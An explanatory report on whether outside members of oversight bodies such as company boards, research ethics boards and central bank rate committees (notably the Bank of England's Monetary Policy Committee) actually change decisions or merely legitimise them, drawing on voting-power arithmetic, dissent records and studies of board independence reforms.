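# Do external members of internal oversight bodies change decisions or only legitimise them?

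## What is an external member, and how can one tell whether they changed a decision?

An internal oversight body is a board, committee or trust that an organisation sets up to review or approve its own decisions. Company boards are the most familiar example. Universities and hospitals have research ethics boards, which approve or refuse studies on human subjects. Nuclear plant operators have safety committees, and central banks have committees that set interest rates. AI companies have recently added similar bodies. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can require the company to halt a model's release. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors.

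Many internal oversight bodies have external (or outside) members, who are not employees or executives of the organisation. The other members are insiders. Supporters expect outsiders to catch mistakes and self-serving decisions that insiders would let through. Sceptics suspect that outsiders leave decisions unchanged and only make them easier for others to accept. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody observes what the same body would have decided without its outsiders.

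### Degrees of being outside

The definition above covers both a retired finance director who holds a large block of the company's shares and a professor who had never dealt with the company before it offered her a seat. Stock exchanges and governance codes therefore define a narrower category, the independent director, who has no job at the company and no material business tie to it.

The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* (NYSE, 2026) requires independent directors to make up a majority of a listed company's board, unless one person or group controls more than half of the votes. A director is not independent if the company employed her within the last three years or paid her more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period. Fees for serving as a director do not count towards the limit, even if she depends on them. A large shareholding does not disqualify her by itself,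 because the exchange is concerned with independence from management. The head of a charity can be an independent director of a company that donates to it, although the company must disclose large gifts. The company's own board makes the final judgement that a director has no material relationship with the company.

According to the Institute of Directors' *Governance Explainer Director Independence*, the UK's corporate governance code lists employment by the company within the last five years among the things likely to impair a director's independence. The code recommends that at least half of the board, excluding the chair, be independent. A board may still present a recent employee as independent if it explains why. So someone who left the company four years ago passes the employment test in New York, but a London board that presents them as independent has to explain its reasons.

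These tests cover jobs, pay and business ties, but give much less attention to who chooses the member and who can remove her. A government minister appoints the external members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee. At companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, a committee of only independent directors must select or recommend candidates for the board. Elsewhere, a chief executive may invite members and decline to renew them, which gives them a reason to be agreeable even if their consulting fees are limited.

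External members also differ in their formal powers. Some may only advise. Others can demand information, delay a decision until they get it, vote on it, veto it, or dismiss the executives who proposed it. A power later in this list is not always stronger than an earlier one. Under NYSE rules, a listed company's compensation committee, on which only independent directors may sit, sets the chief executive's pay and can hire its own consultants and lawyers at the company's expense. A committee that cannot hire its own advisers has to judge management's proposal using management's figures, even if it can veto the proposal.

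### Influence as a counterfactual

Influence is the difference between the decision a body takes and the decision it would have taken without the external member. The idea has a long history in political science. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, proposed to measure one actor's power over another as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(outcome, if the actor acts) − P(outcome, if the actor does not act)

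Suppose the Senate passes a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television, and with probability 0.1 if the president stays silent. Dahl's measure of the president's power over the outcome, M, is the difference, 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the actor has no power over that outcome, even if he often gets the result he wants. M is negative if the actor's attempt makes the outcome less likely. Dahl imagines a father whose son reliably goes swimming when asked to mow the lawn. An external member would likewise have negative power if their objections made management more determined to go ahead.

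Dahl adds two conditions. The actor must have some connection with the people he supposedly influences, and he must act before they respond. Dahl gives the example of a company president whose top officials immediately comply with each of his new policies. Investigation then shows that every one of those policies came from the head of the sales department.

On a committee, "without the external member" can mean that the seat stays empty, that an insider fills it, or that a different outsider does. An outsider who seems indispensable compared with an empty seat may seem replaceable compared with another outsider. Dahl compares what happens when the member acts with what happens when she doesn't, so his test misses the influence of a member who never needs to speak because the insiders have already considered what she would say.

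An external member can change a decision in five ways. The simplest is the pivotal vote, which decides the outcome when the other votes are evenly split. Argument is probably more common. The member persuades colleagues to change or reject a proposal, and the final vote may well be unanimous. Anticipatory influence occurs before the body sees a proposal, when insiders alter or drop it because they expect an external member to object. It leaves the least evidence of the five because the body never sees the original version.

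Requests for information affect decisions by delaying them. A member who asks for a missing test result before she will approve a project may learn something that changes the decision, or the delay alone may stop a project with a fixed deadline. Finally, a member can object in public or resign, which can bring in journalists, regulators, investors or the organisation's own staff and make the decision harder to keep. A credible threat to resign can have the same effect without the resignation, and is then a source of anticipatory influence.

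### Legitimation with and without influence

External members legitimise a decision when their participation makes outsiders more willing to accept it, whether or not those members changed it. They can also influence the decision itself, and either effect can occur with or without the other. An ethics board may force changes to a study and also reassure the patients who enrol in it. A company may print the names of eminent advisers in its annual report but never send them a document. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for one version of this, in which an organisation adopts a formal structure but does not change its practice. A confidential committee may stop a project that the public never hears about, which is influence without legitimation.

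External members can both legitimise decisions and change them, so evidence that a company gained public trust by appointing outsiders does not show that they had no influence. Even if an organisation appoints advisers only for their reputation, they could still influence its decisions by threatening to withdraw their support.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their account, real authority depends on who has the information. Someone who has the right to approve a decision but cannot judge it therefore has little real authority over it.

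Their model has two parties, a principal with formal authority and an agent who looks for projects and proposes one. A board and its management are among their examples. The agent learns what the available projects are worth with probability e. The principal, at some cost in effort, learns it with probability E. If she knows, she picks the project she prefers, worth B to her. If she does not know, she accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is therefore

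EB + (1 − E)eαB, less the cost of her effort.

The second term describes rubber-stamping. In that case she has formal authority and the agent has real authority.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the record. Suppose the probability that both parties prefer the same project (α in the simplest version of the model) is 0.7, and the principal is a committee of outsiders that informs itself about one proposal in five. With full information, the committee would agree with 70 percent of management's proposals. It discovers the conflict in only a fifth of the other 30 percent, so it overrules 6 percent of proposals and approves 24 percent that it would have rejected had it known more. An observer sees a 94 percent approval rate but cannot tell which of the approved proposals the committee would have rejected with full information. If the committee instead investigates everything,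 approvals fall to 70 percent, then rise to 100 percent once management learns to bring only projects that will pass. In this example, the approval rate is highest when the committee's influence is greatest. Aghion and Tirole make the general point that anyone who counts how often a superior overrules subordinates must correct for the proposals that the subordinates censored in advance.

Several things move real authority towards the agent without changing the formal rules. A principal with too many matters to supervise learns less about each. When a matter is urgent, she investigates only briefly before approving, because waiting for more information risks losing the opportunity. Late involvement is worse. The two economists remark in a footnote that company directors and external members of a thesis jury usually have to approve the annual report or the thesis if they waited for the finished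 document before getting involved. KPMG's *UK corporate governance code guidance for boards* (2024) lists similar causes of poor board decisions, including inadequate information, insufficient notice, reluctance to involve non-executive directors and a habit of bringing matters to the board for sign-off instead of debate.

Asking insiders to be more forthcoming may not help. In the model, an agent whose interests differ sharply from the principal's does better by withholding information that would make her investigation easier, because an informed principal is more likely to overrule him. Close checking also has a drawback, because an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to develop good proposals.

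An uninformed committee can sometimes still influence a decision, though. The result assumes that the agent's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing, which is a strange assumption for a reactor modification or a drug trial. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would harm the principal, and she can verify what the agent tells her, then even an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the harmful ones. This may be the most useful passage in the paper for a safety committee, but it depends heavily on the committee being able to verify what it is told.

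### The arithmetic of a nine-member committee

Pivotal votes are the one route of influence that allows an exact calculation. Take a committee of nine that decides by simple majority. A member's vote changes the outcome only if the other eight split 4–4. There are 70 ways for eight people to split evenly, so if each votes for the proposal independently with probability p, the chance of a split is

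70 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁴.

With p = 0.5 this comes to 27 percent, the figure *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) gives for the same committee. But most proposals that reach a committee are likely to pass. With p = 0.8 the chance drops to 4.6 percent, or about one decision in 22. At eight decisions a year, a member would cast a pivotal vote less than once every two and a half years.

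Blocs change the picture further. Gelman works through the case in which five of the nine agree to vote together. Each of the five gains power, because each can hope to swing the bloc, and the other four have none at all. Put five insiders in the bloc and no external member is ever pivotal, whatever the outsiders think and however they vote. Smaller blocs leave them something:

| How the nine members vote | Chance that a given external member is pivotal |
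|---|---|
| All independently, each 50% likely to vote for | 27.3% |
| All independently, each 80% likely to vote for | 4.6% |
| Three insiders as a bloc, six external members independently at 50% | 15.6% |
| Four insiders as a bloc, five external members independently at 50% | 6.3% |
| Five insiders as a bloc | 0% |

An outside majority offers less protection than it seems to if its members vote independently. On a body with five outsiders and four insiders who vote as a bloc, an external member's vote is decisive only if the other four outsiders all vote against the insiders. If the insiders always back the proposal and each outsider has an 80 percent chance of backing it, this happens about once in 625 decisions. Outsiders who vote together can defeat the insiders every time.

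The coin-flip assumption behind these numbers is a convention. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, call it unrealistic and show that it fails badly for elections, which are much less close than coin flips would make them. Colleagues who read the same papers and listen to the same chief executive do not vote independently either. The definition of voting power is a limit that bears more directly on influence. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx define it as the effect of changing one vote while all the others stay fixed, which deliberately leaves out anything a member's position might convey to the others. An external member with no voting power can still persuade the other members. The arithmetic does show that a minority of outsiders facing a united majority of insiders can influence a decision only by some means other than voting.

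### Why counting dissents misleads

A dissent is a recorded vote or opinion against the majority or against management's proposal. The number of dissents is a poor measure of influence and can overstate or understate it. People may still use it to measure independence, because dissents are public and easy to count.

The best evidence on the gap between votes and views comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve and publishes transcripts of its meetings after some years. Its members are all Federal Reserve officials, so this is evidence about dissent in general, not about dissent by outsiders. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members said with how they voted between 1989 and 1997, under the chairman Alan Greenspan. In her corrected figures, voting members spoke against his interest-rate proposal 11.8 percent of the time (about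 86 cases), but only 7.5 percent of official votes (about 55) were dissents. The official vote also covered the committee's announced leaning about its next move, which voters spoke against 19.1 percent of the time. Participants without a vote that year spoke against the rate proposal more often than voters did, in 19.3 percent of cases.

Meade suggests that members who object may still vote yes because they consider the difference small, think that many dissents would weaken the institution, or feel that they should support the chairman, who has to defend the decision before Congress. They may also object in order to influence the next meeting, an attempt that the vote would not show. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024), an analysis of the committee's language, also says that members dissent only if they feel very strongly that the decision is wrong. Judges have shown the same habit. Meade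 cites research on the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40 percent of their private conference votes but in only 9 percent of official decisions.

*Reading the Room with AI* (2026) tries to directly measure the disagreement that members of a consensus-minded committee do not put into their votes. It compares an index of this hidden dissent with the share of dissenting votes. The correlation between the two is 0.23 in levels and 0.47 in changes from quarter to quarter. They move together somewhat, but anyone who used the votes to infer hidden dissent would often be wrong.

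A unanimous vote may mean that the external members deferred, but it may equally mean that they persuaded everyone or that management fixed the proposal before the meeting. A long record of dissent is also ambiguous, since it may belong to an unusually independent member who is outvoted every time and whose votes have changed no decisions.

Some evidence suggests that dissenting reduces a member's influence. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2023) coded the interest rate that each participant wanted at 268 meetings of the Federal Reserve's committee between 1966 and 1990, and estimated how far the final decision moved with each person's preference. It moved almost one-for-one with the chair's and much less with anyone else's. After a member dissented, the link between that member's preferences and later decisions weakened significantly. The researchers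 interpret this as punishment, but members may also start to dissent when their views are drifting away from the committee's, which would weaken the link without any punishment.

The chair's near-perfect record also deserves some suspicion. Dahl described the problem when he ranked US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions followed their votes. A senator with no views who guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would rank first. Dahl called him a chameleon and said that the Senate has power over such a senator. Similarly, a chair who listens carefully and then proposes what the committee would have accepted anyway will show the same one-for-one pattern as a chair who dictates. An external member who is always on the winning side could also be either a leader or a chameleon, and one cannot tell which from her votes.

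### What each research method can detect

Voting records can show pivotal votes and open dissent, but not argument, delay or anticipatory influence. Where a committee works by consensus, votes hardly vary, which makes it difficult to work out what the members wanted, as Baerg and Lowe (2018) point out about central banks. Minutes and transcripts add who said what and in which order, so they can show a member changing other people's minds, but they leave out whatever people settled beforehand. Publishing them can also make members less candid. Howes and colleagues left out the meetings after 1990 because Greenspan's decision in 1993 to release transcripts made members less willing to dissent or voice controversial views. A researcher who sits in on meetings sees more, including questions nobody could answer and proposals their sponsors quietly withdrew. But few organisations admit observers,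 those that do may not be typical, and members may behave better with a stranger in the room.

Other methods compare results without examining the discussion. When a new law forces some companies to add independent directors, researchers can compare them with companies that already had enough. This comparison captures the combined effect of all five routes, including anticipatory influence, but cannot separate them. It is the closest available test of an outsider against the insider who would otherwise have had the seat, though it may also pick up the effects of other reforms in the same law, and it measures the kind of outsider that a reluctant company chooses. Researchers can also study directors who die suddenly, because their departure is unrelated to the company's fortunes. The movement of the share price in the following days indicates how much investors valued the director, but it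 does not identify any decision that the director changed. If investors valued the director's good name because it reassured customers and regulators, the fall in the share price would measure legitimation.

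## Do outside members of monetary committees change interest rates?

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates, and the Bank publishes how each member votes. Researchers therefore know more about the committee's external members than about those on almost any other internal oversight body. Each of the nine members has one vote, and the majority decides. The five internal members are senior executives of the Bank, including the Governor and the deputy governors. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heads the Treasury, appoints the four external members from outside the Bank.

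*What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?* (Hansen and McMahon, 2010) describes how the committee made decisions in its first decade. Members heard the staff's analysis, discussed the economy for a day, and then each explained which rate they favoured. The Governor spoke last and proposed a rate he believed would win a majority. Members then voted for it or named the rate they preferred. An external member who had persuaded the Governor before he made his proposal therefore had no reason to dissent.

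### Who dissents

External members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee dissent more often than internal ones. Harris and Spencer (2008), in *Decade of Dissent*, counted 153 dissenting votes at 121 meetings between June 1997 and May 2007. External members cast 102 of them, about 22 percent of their votes, and internal members cast 51, about 9 percent of theirs. Externals usually dissented in favour of a lower rate than the majority wanted (73 of 102 dissents), and internals in favour of a higher one (41 of 51). Spencer (2006), in *The Dissent Voting Behaviour of Bank of England MPC Members*, had already found this pattern in the committee's first six years.

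External members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee dissented more than internal members, according to both Harris and Spencer's table and Petra Gerlach-Kristen's 2009 study, *Outsiders at the Bank of England's MPC*. Harris and Spencer write that Gerlach-Kristen's 2003 article in Central Banking, *Insiders and outsiders at the Bank of England*, showed internal members dissenting more. This is almost certainly a slip, since Hansen and McMahon (2008), in *Delayed Doves*, credit the same article with the opposite finding.

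Harris and Spencer's more serious point is that dividing the committee into internals and externals is too simple. Four externals (DeAnne Julius, Sushil Wadhwani, Stephen Nickell and Christopher Allsopp) cast 51 of the 73 external votes for lower rates. Six of the fourteen externals dissented more often for higher rates than for lower ones, and Richard Lambert attended 34 meetings without dissenting at all. Among the internals, Mervyn King alone cast 13 of the 41 dissents for higher rates. In *A decade of dissent* (2011), the published version of the study, Harris, Levine and Spencer again found large differences between individuals and only a weak role for their previous careers. Besley, Meads and Surico, in *Insiders versus outsiders in monetary policy making*, found no significant difference in how the two groups responded to economic forecasts. (Besley was an external member himself.)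 If a few strong-minded people produce most of the dissent, an external seat may matter only when such a person fills it.

Eijffinger, Mahieu and Raes (2013), in *Inferring Hawks and Doves from Voting Records*, placed each member on a scale from dovish (favouring lower rates) to hawkish (favouring higher ones). They found that neither group was more hawkish overall, but that internals clustered near the middle and nearly all of the most extreme members were external. This helps to explain why externals dissent so much. It also suggests that they have less influence, because under majority rule the member in the middle tends to decide. *The Policy Choices and Reaction Functions of Bank of England MPC Members* likewise reports that internals are more likely to vote as a bloc and to be on the winning side, and argues that the committee's structure favours internals' choices.

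Outsiders' dissents may affect later decisions. Gerlach-Kristen found that dissents by outsiders helped forecast future changes in interest rates, while dissents by insiders did not. The outsiders may have gradually persuaded their colleagues, or they may have reacted sooner to a weakening economy to which the rest of the committee would have reacted anyway. Gerlach-Kristen's own explanation is closer to the second. In her model, outsiders are more averse to recessions than insiders and less certain about the right level of interest rates.

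### Externals change after a year

*Delayed Doves* partly answers the objection that votes depend more on who the members are than on whether they are internal or external. Hansen and McMahon studied 122 meetings up to August 2007 and compared members who voted at the same meeting, and so faced the same economy. New externals voted for about the same rates as internals. After twelve months on the committee, externals voted for rates about 0.06 percentage points lower, while internals did not change significantly. A smaller shift remained when Hansen and McMahon compared each member only with their own earlier votes, and differences in personality or training cannot explain such a shift. Charles Bean, an internal, and Stephen Nickell, an external, also had similar backgrounds, as both had been economics professors at the London School of Economics before joining the committee.

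Hansen and McMahon find this puzzling. In their model of ideal behaviour, members share what they know, learn from experience and care only about hitting the inflation target. Two members who agree at the start should never drift apart systematically. Since externals and internals did, at least one group was not behaving ideally. The internals may have been too rigid, even though the externals were the ones who moved.

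The effect on decisions was probably small. Averaged over new and experienced members, and allowing for age, education and career, internals voted for rates only about 0.03 percentage points higher than externals did. Because the committee normally moves rates in steps of a quarter of a point, Hansen and McMahon calculate that an average internal in an external's seat would vote for a higher rate about 11 percent more of the time. If the other eight members voted by coin flip, that seat would decide the outcome 27 percent of the time, so the swap would change roughly 3 percent of decisions. They also doubt that experienced externals often changed the result, since only about three of them serve at any one time. However, they point out that financial markets react to the published votes, so a dissent for lower rates can reduce market interest rates even when the dissenter loses.

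### A model of one member's vote

An external member may vote for a lower rate because she reads the economy differently, or because she worries less about inflation. Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, try to separate the two explanations. In their model, the committee chooses between a higher and a lower rate without knowing whether the economy is in a high-inflation state, which calls for the higher rate, or a low-inflation state, which calls for the lower one.

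All members start with the same probability q that the economy is in the high-inflation state, based on public data, staff forecasts and what their colleagues have said. Each member also makes a private assessment, s. It is 1 on average in the high-inflation state and 0 on average in the low-inflation state, with a standard deviation of σ. A smaller σ means a more precise assessment, which the researchers call expertise. By Bayes' rule, the member's final probability p of high inflation satisfies

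ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + (2s − 1)/(2σ²).

The first term on the right is the shared view, and the second is what her own assessment adds. An assessment above one half makes high inflation seem more likely, and its effect is larger if she is precise.

A member's preferences determine how sure she must be that inflation is high before she votes for the higher rate. Her loss is θ if the rate is too low when inflation is high, and 1 − θ if it is too high when inflation is low. If she thinks inflation is high with probability p, her expected loss is θp from voting low and (1 − θ)(1 − p) from voting high, so she votes high when p is at least 1 − θ. A hawk with θ = 0.8 votes high if she thinks the probability of high inflation is at least 20 percent.

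Suppose the shared view is evenly balanced (q = 0.5), and two members both make an assessment of s = 0.8 and have θ = 0.4. Each will vote for the higher rate if she thinks high inflation is at least 60 percent likely. For a member with σ = 0.5, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so she puts the probability of high inflation at 0.77 and votes for the higher rate. For a member with σ = 1, it is 0.6/2 = 0.3, so she puts the probability at 0.57 and votes for the lower rate. They vote differently, despite having the same preferences and assessment, because the second member has less reason to rely on her assessment.

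### What the model finds

Hansen and colleagues applied the model to 142 meetings between June 1997 and March 2009. At least one member disagreed with the majority at 64 percent of them. They estimated the shared view from a Reuters survey in which 30 to 50 City economists predicted, shortly before each meeting, what the committee would do.

| | Internal members | External members |
|---|---|---|
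| Spread of private assessments (σ) | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Weight on avoiding too low a rate (θ) | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Probability of high inflation needed to vote high | 35% | 66% |

Internal members therefore appear both better informed and more hawkish. The difference in precision is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent range from 0.02 to 0.30. The difference in preferences depends on the table's assumption that members vote for whatever they think is right. If they instead vote as though their own vote will decide the outcome, the estimates of θ become nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.51. The table's assumption predicts actual votes slightly better.

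The researchers then simulated committees of different sizes. When the shared view is evenly balanced, one internal member chooses the right rate about 90 percent of the time. Five internal members choose it about 99 percent of the time, and another four add only one to three percentage points. A committee of nine external members chooses the right rate in 95 percent of meetings.

The economist Alan Blinder had argued that external members could still help by moderating hawkish internal members. Hansen and colleagues found that this happens when the public evidence points towards high rates, because externals are then more willing to act on private doubts. When the evidence points towards low rates, the externals' own bias makes them too slow to raise rates. The gains and losses roughly cancel out, so the researchers favour a small committee of well-informed internals, though they accept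 that externals may add something their model does not capture.

The same estimates can be used to measure influence more directly, by calculating how often externals change the committee's decision. If five internals and four externals have the estimated values of σ and θ, and q is 0.5, the full committee would reach a different decision from the five internals alone in about 1.5 percent of meetings. Most of these changes would be improvements. They are rare because the internals usually agree with each other and outvote the externals.

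### Persuasion before the vote

The 1.5 percent measures only the influence of external members' votes. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how a member's presence changes other members' votes. If it does change them, the simulations show what would happen if some members lost their votes but stayed in the room as advisers, because the externals' arguments would already have affected the shared view, q.

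Discussion could matter more than voting. In *Monetary Policy Committees and the Benefits of Deliberation*, Gerlach-Kristen (2003) simulated policymakers who each see the economy imperfectly, and measured how far their interest rates were from the ideal. The average squared error was 0.0070 for a single policymaker and 0.0045 for a committee of ten that voted without talking. Talking before the vote roughly halved the committee's error, to 0.0022, even though members could not convey their views perfectly. The exact numbers depend on values that Gerlach-Kristen chose for illustration, and all her policymakers want the same thing. Still, the results show that a study of votes alone could miss a large effect of discussion.

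The model also takes the two possible rates as given, so it cannot detect whether an external member changed the options the committee was considering. The votes don't show whether the Governor changed his mind, either. Eddie George, the Governor until 2003, voted 74 times and never dissented. According to Hansen and McMahon, he always voted with the majority, whatever his starting position. He may have led the committee or, like Dahl's chameleon, followed it. If he moved his proposal towards the externals' position to avoid a split, the model would not detect their influence.

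The model could also overstate the expertise of internal members. It uses no data on later inflation, so it estimates which rate was right from the survey and from how the votes cluster at each meeting, assuming that members make their errors independently. But internal members work together every day and tend to vote as a bloc, so if they share a mistake, their agreement could look like precision.

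### Different information, or a wish to look different?

Hansen and McMahon, two of the three researchers, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about expertise from the same 142 meetings. In *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?*, they estimated a σ of 1.03 for externals and 1.72 for internals, meaning that externals were more precise. They identified private information from how often a member departed from the City economists' view. When those economists put the probability of the high-inflation state at 75 percent, a typical internal had a 98 percent chance of voting for the higher rate, compared with 75 percent for a typical external.

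The 2010 method scores members higher for disagreeing with the City, while the 2014 method scores them higher for agreeing with the pattern of votes at the meeting. Both have obvious weaknesses. For example, a member who voted by tossing a coin would often disagree with the City and so look well informed by the 2010 method. Hansen and McMahon claimed only that externals had different information, not necessarily more or better, and that seems safe. Neither paper compares the votes with later inflation, so it remains unsettled whether the externals' information was better.

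External members might also disagree to impress whoever decides on their reappointment. Hansen and McMahon could test this because externals had little reason to expect a second term between January 2000 and February 2003. In January 2000 Willem Buiter, one of the first externals, wrote an open letter to the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, arguing that externals should serve only one term. Brown reappointed none of the original externals, but in February 2003 he reappointed Stephen Nickell.

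New externals departed from the City's view much more when they could hope for reappointment. Their estimated σ was 0.88 then and 2.70 in the years when reappointment seemed unlikely. Internals showed no such change. Hansen and McMahon conclude that some externals may have exaggerated how much they knew. The evidence is suggestive at best. Only 143 external votes fall in the three-year period, and the difference just misses significance at the 5 percent level, although it is significant with another measure of the shared view. *Delayed Doves* had found no effect of reappointment in the same episode, but it tested whether externals' average vote changed. A member who sometimes votes above the consensus and sometimes below it can stand out without changing her average.

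At the Bank of England, the hope of reappointment seems to have encouraged external members to disagree, although the usual worry is that it makes members too agreeable. This is probably because the Chancellor, not the Governor, reappoints them. The Bank says it wants externals for the thinking they bring from elsewhere, so a member who always agreed with the Governor would have given the Chancellor little reason to reappoint her. Exaggerated disagreement can still lead to bad decisions, however. Hansen and McMahon suggest limiting externals to one term or appointing more academics, who have less to gain from a second term because they have research careers to return to. They add that a one-term limit may have a drawback, since the hope of reappointment may have kept externals from moving even further towards low rates.

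### The close votes

At every regular meeting from January to September 2008, the external member David Blanchflower voted for a lower rate than the committee set. He was usually heavily outvoted. In August the committee kept rates unchanged, while one member voted for a rise and Blanchflower for a cut. (City AM's *Once bitten, twice inflated* later described that summer's vote as unanimous.) Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, and in November the whole committee voted for a cut of one and a half percentage points. Blanchflower had been right about the direction, but his votes had not changed the decisions. He later complained that Governor King controlled the hiring and firing of the team that produced the Bank's forecasts, and that the team had to reach conclusions King agreed with. Blanchflower was hardly a neutral witness, but if his account is right, the external members had equal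 votes and still had to argue against forecasts that the Governor controlled.

For some years after that, the five internal members voted as a bloc, so external votes could hardly have changed a decision. The New Statesman reported a count of the committee's dissents by Kristin Forbes, a former external member. In the committee's first 16 years, about 10 percent of votes went against the majority, and internal members cast a third of those. From 2014 to the time of her count, 3 percent of votes were dissents, and internal members cast none of them.

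More recently, the internal members have divided again, and several decisions have been decided by one vote. The Bank's published votes let us estimate what the five internal members would have decided on their own. The table also includes a case from August 2005.

| Meeting | Decision (all 5–4) | Internals for and against | Externals for and against | Internal majority on the winning side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
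| August 2005 | Cut to 4.5% | 1–4 | 4–0 | No |
| September 2023 | Hold at 5.25% | 4–1 | 1–3 | Yes |
| August 2025 | Cut to 4% | 3–2 | 2–2 | Yes |
| November 2025 | Hold at 4% | 3–2 | 2–2 | Yes |
| December 2025 | Cut to 3.75% | 3–2 | 2–2 | Yes |
| February 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 3–2 | 2–2 | Yes |

The clearest example of external members changing an interest rate is the Bank of England's decision in August 2005. All four external members voted for a cut, as did Charles Bean, the Bank's chief economist. They outvoted Governor King and the other three internal members, who wanted no change. The rate was cut to 4.5 percent and stayed there for a year.

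In September 2023 the vote was just as close, but four of the five internal members wanted to hold rates. Swati Dhingra was the only external member who agreed with them. Her vote was pivotal in the sense that the committee would have raised rates if she had voted with the other three externals. But if her seat had been empty, the vote would have tied 4–4, and the Governor, who wanted to hold, would have had the casting vote.

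The August 2025 meeting needed a second round of voting, which City AM calls unprecedented. Alan Taylor, an external member, first voted for a half-point cut, while four members wanted a quarter-point cut and four wanted no change. No option had a majority until Taylor switched to the smaller cut. His role was highly visible, but three of the five internal members had wanted that cut from the start. At this meeting and the next three in the table, the external members split evenly, so their votes cancelled out. Governor Andrew Bailey was on the winning side every time, and the decision changed when he changed his vote.

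These comparisons assume that the internals would have voted the same way without hearing the externals. That is doubtful when the internals are split 3–2, because an external could have changed the result by persuading just one of them.

### Australia's outside majority

Outsiders on the Reserve Bank of Australia's old board had much more formal power than those at the Bank of England. *Delayed Doves* notes that external members held six of the nine seats. The Governor, the Deputy Governor and the head of the Treasury held the other three. If the six had voted together, they could have rejected any proposal.

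An independent review for the Australian government nevertheless concluded in 2023 that the outside members did too little to challenge the bank's view. Most came from business and had limited experience of monetary policy. They served part-time, relied on the bank's staff for analysis, and received a recommended decision from the Governor. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the outsiders had formal authority, but the people with the information had much of the real authority. British external members have fewer seats, but many have been professional economists who could question a forecast.

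The reform kept the outside majority and was meant to make it better informed. In March 2025 a separate Monetary Policy Board took over interest rates, again with six outside members alongside the Governor, the Deputy Governor and the head of the Treasury. The review had called for outside members to have more economic expertise and to spend more time on the role. The new board publishes the number of votes on each side, but not who cast them. In July 2025 it voted 6–3 to leave rates unchanged, when markets had expected a cut. The public cannot tell whether the three dissenters were outsiders. The old board did not publish its votes, so the public also cannot compare this split with those before the reform.

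## Do companies decide differently when more directors are independent?

Company boards rarely publish their members' votes, so researchers cannot count dissents as they do at the Bank of England. But the profits, share prices and chief executive dismissals of thousands of listed companies are public, so most researchers test whether companies with more independent directors act or perform differently. This does not show what the directors said in the boardroom.

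### Why comparing companies misleads

*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) studied large American companies over long periods. It measured a board's independence as its share of independent directors minus its share of insiders. Companies whose boards were more independent did not perform better. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but the study found no evidence that this helped them.

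Struggling companies tend to add independent directors, which makes it hard to judge the directors' effect by comparing companies. Suppose a struggling company would earn 4 percent a year with its old board but earns 6 percent after adding independent directors, while a healthy company that left its board alone earns 10 percent. Comparing the two companies could make independent directors look harmful, even though they raised the struggling company's earnings.

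A chief executive's success also affects who sits on the board. Graham, Kim and Leary, in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, used data from 1920 to 2011 and found that boards become more independent when the chief executive changes and less independent the longer he stays, especially if the company does well, though the effect of tenure was small. The bias can also make independent directors look more effective than they are. Those who care about their reputations may prefer to join boards that already supervise management closely. Such boards would then have more independent directors and dismiss more chief executives, even if the independent directors caused none of the dismissals.

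Bhagat and Bolton (2013), in *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, found that companies with more independent boards had worse operating performance before 2002 and better operating performance afterwards. Independent directors may have become more useful after the reforms of that year. But since the correlation changed sign within a ten-year sample, it may mainly reflect which companies were choosing independent boards at the time.

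Profit is an indirect measure of a board's influence. If a board reverses several of management's decisions, some wisely and some not, average profit may not change.

### When stock exchanges forced boards to change

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq wrote new rules for listed companies. These rules, which took effect in 2004 and 2005, introduced today's requirements that a majority of directors be independent and that the nominating, pay and audit committees be fully independent. Many companies already complied, so they could serve as a comparison group.

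*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used regulations of this kind to estimate how adding outside directors affects company performance. Performance improved where outsiders could easily get information about the company and worsened where this was difficult. Outsiders might easily understand a retailer with simple accounts, for example, but struggle to understand a company developing an unfamiliar technology. Gains at some companies and losses at others could cancel out, which may be why earlier comparisons found no effect.

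The losses are also evidence of influence. If outsiders approved whatever management proposed, adding them should have made little difference. In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues suggest that poorly informed directors may lead a company to make unprofitable decisions. But the losses could have other causes. Insiders who knew the business may have left to make room, or managers may have told the new board less.

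*Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) points out that some companies newly complied by reclassifying directors they already had, which the definition of independence allowed. The paper treats these companies as a placebo group because only their directors' label changed.

*Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2019) examines one decision, the dismissal of the chief executive. Guo and Masulis followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009 and used news reports to separate dismissals from voluntary departures. About 2 percent of companies dismissed their chief executive in a given year. They left out dismissals for breaking the law or company rules, since poor performance did not cause them.

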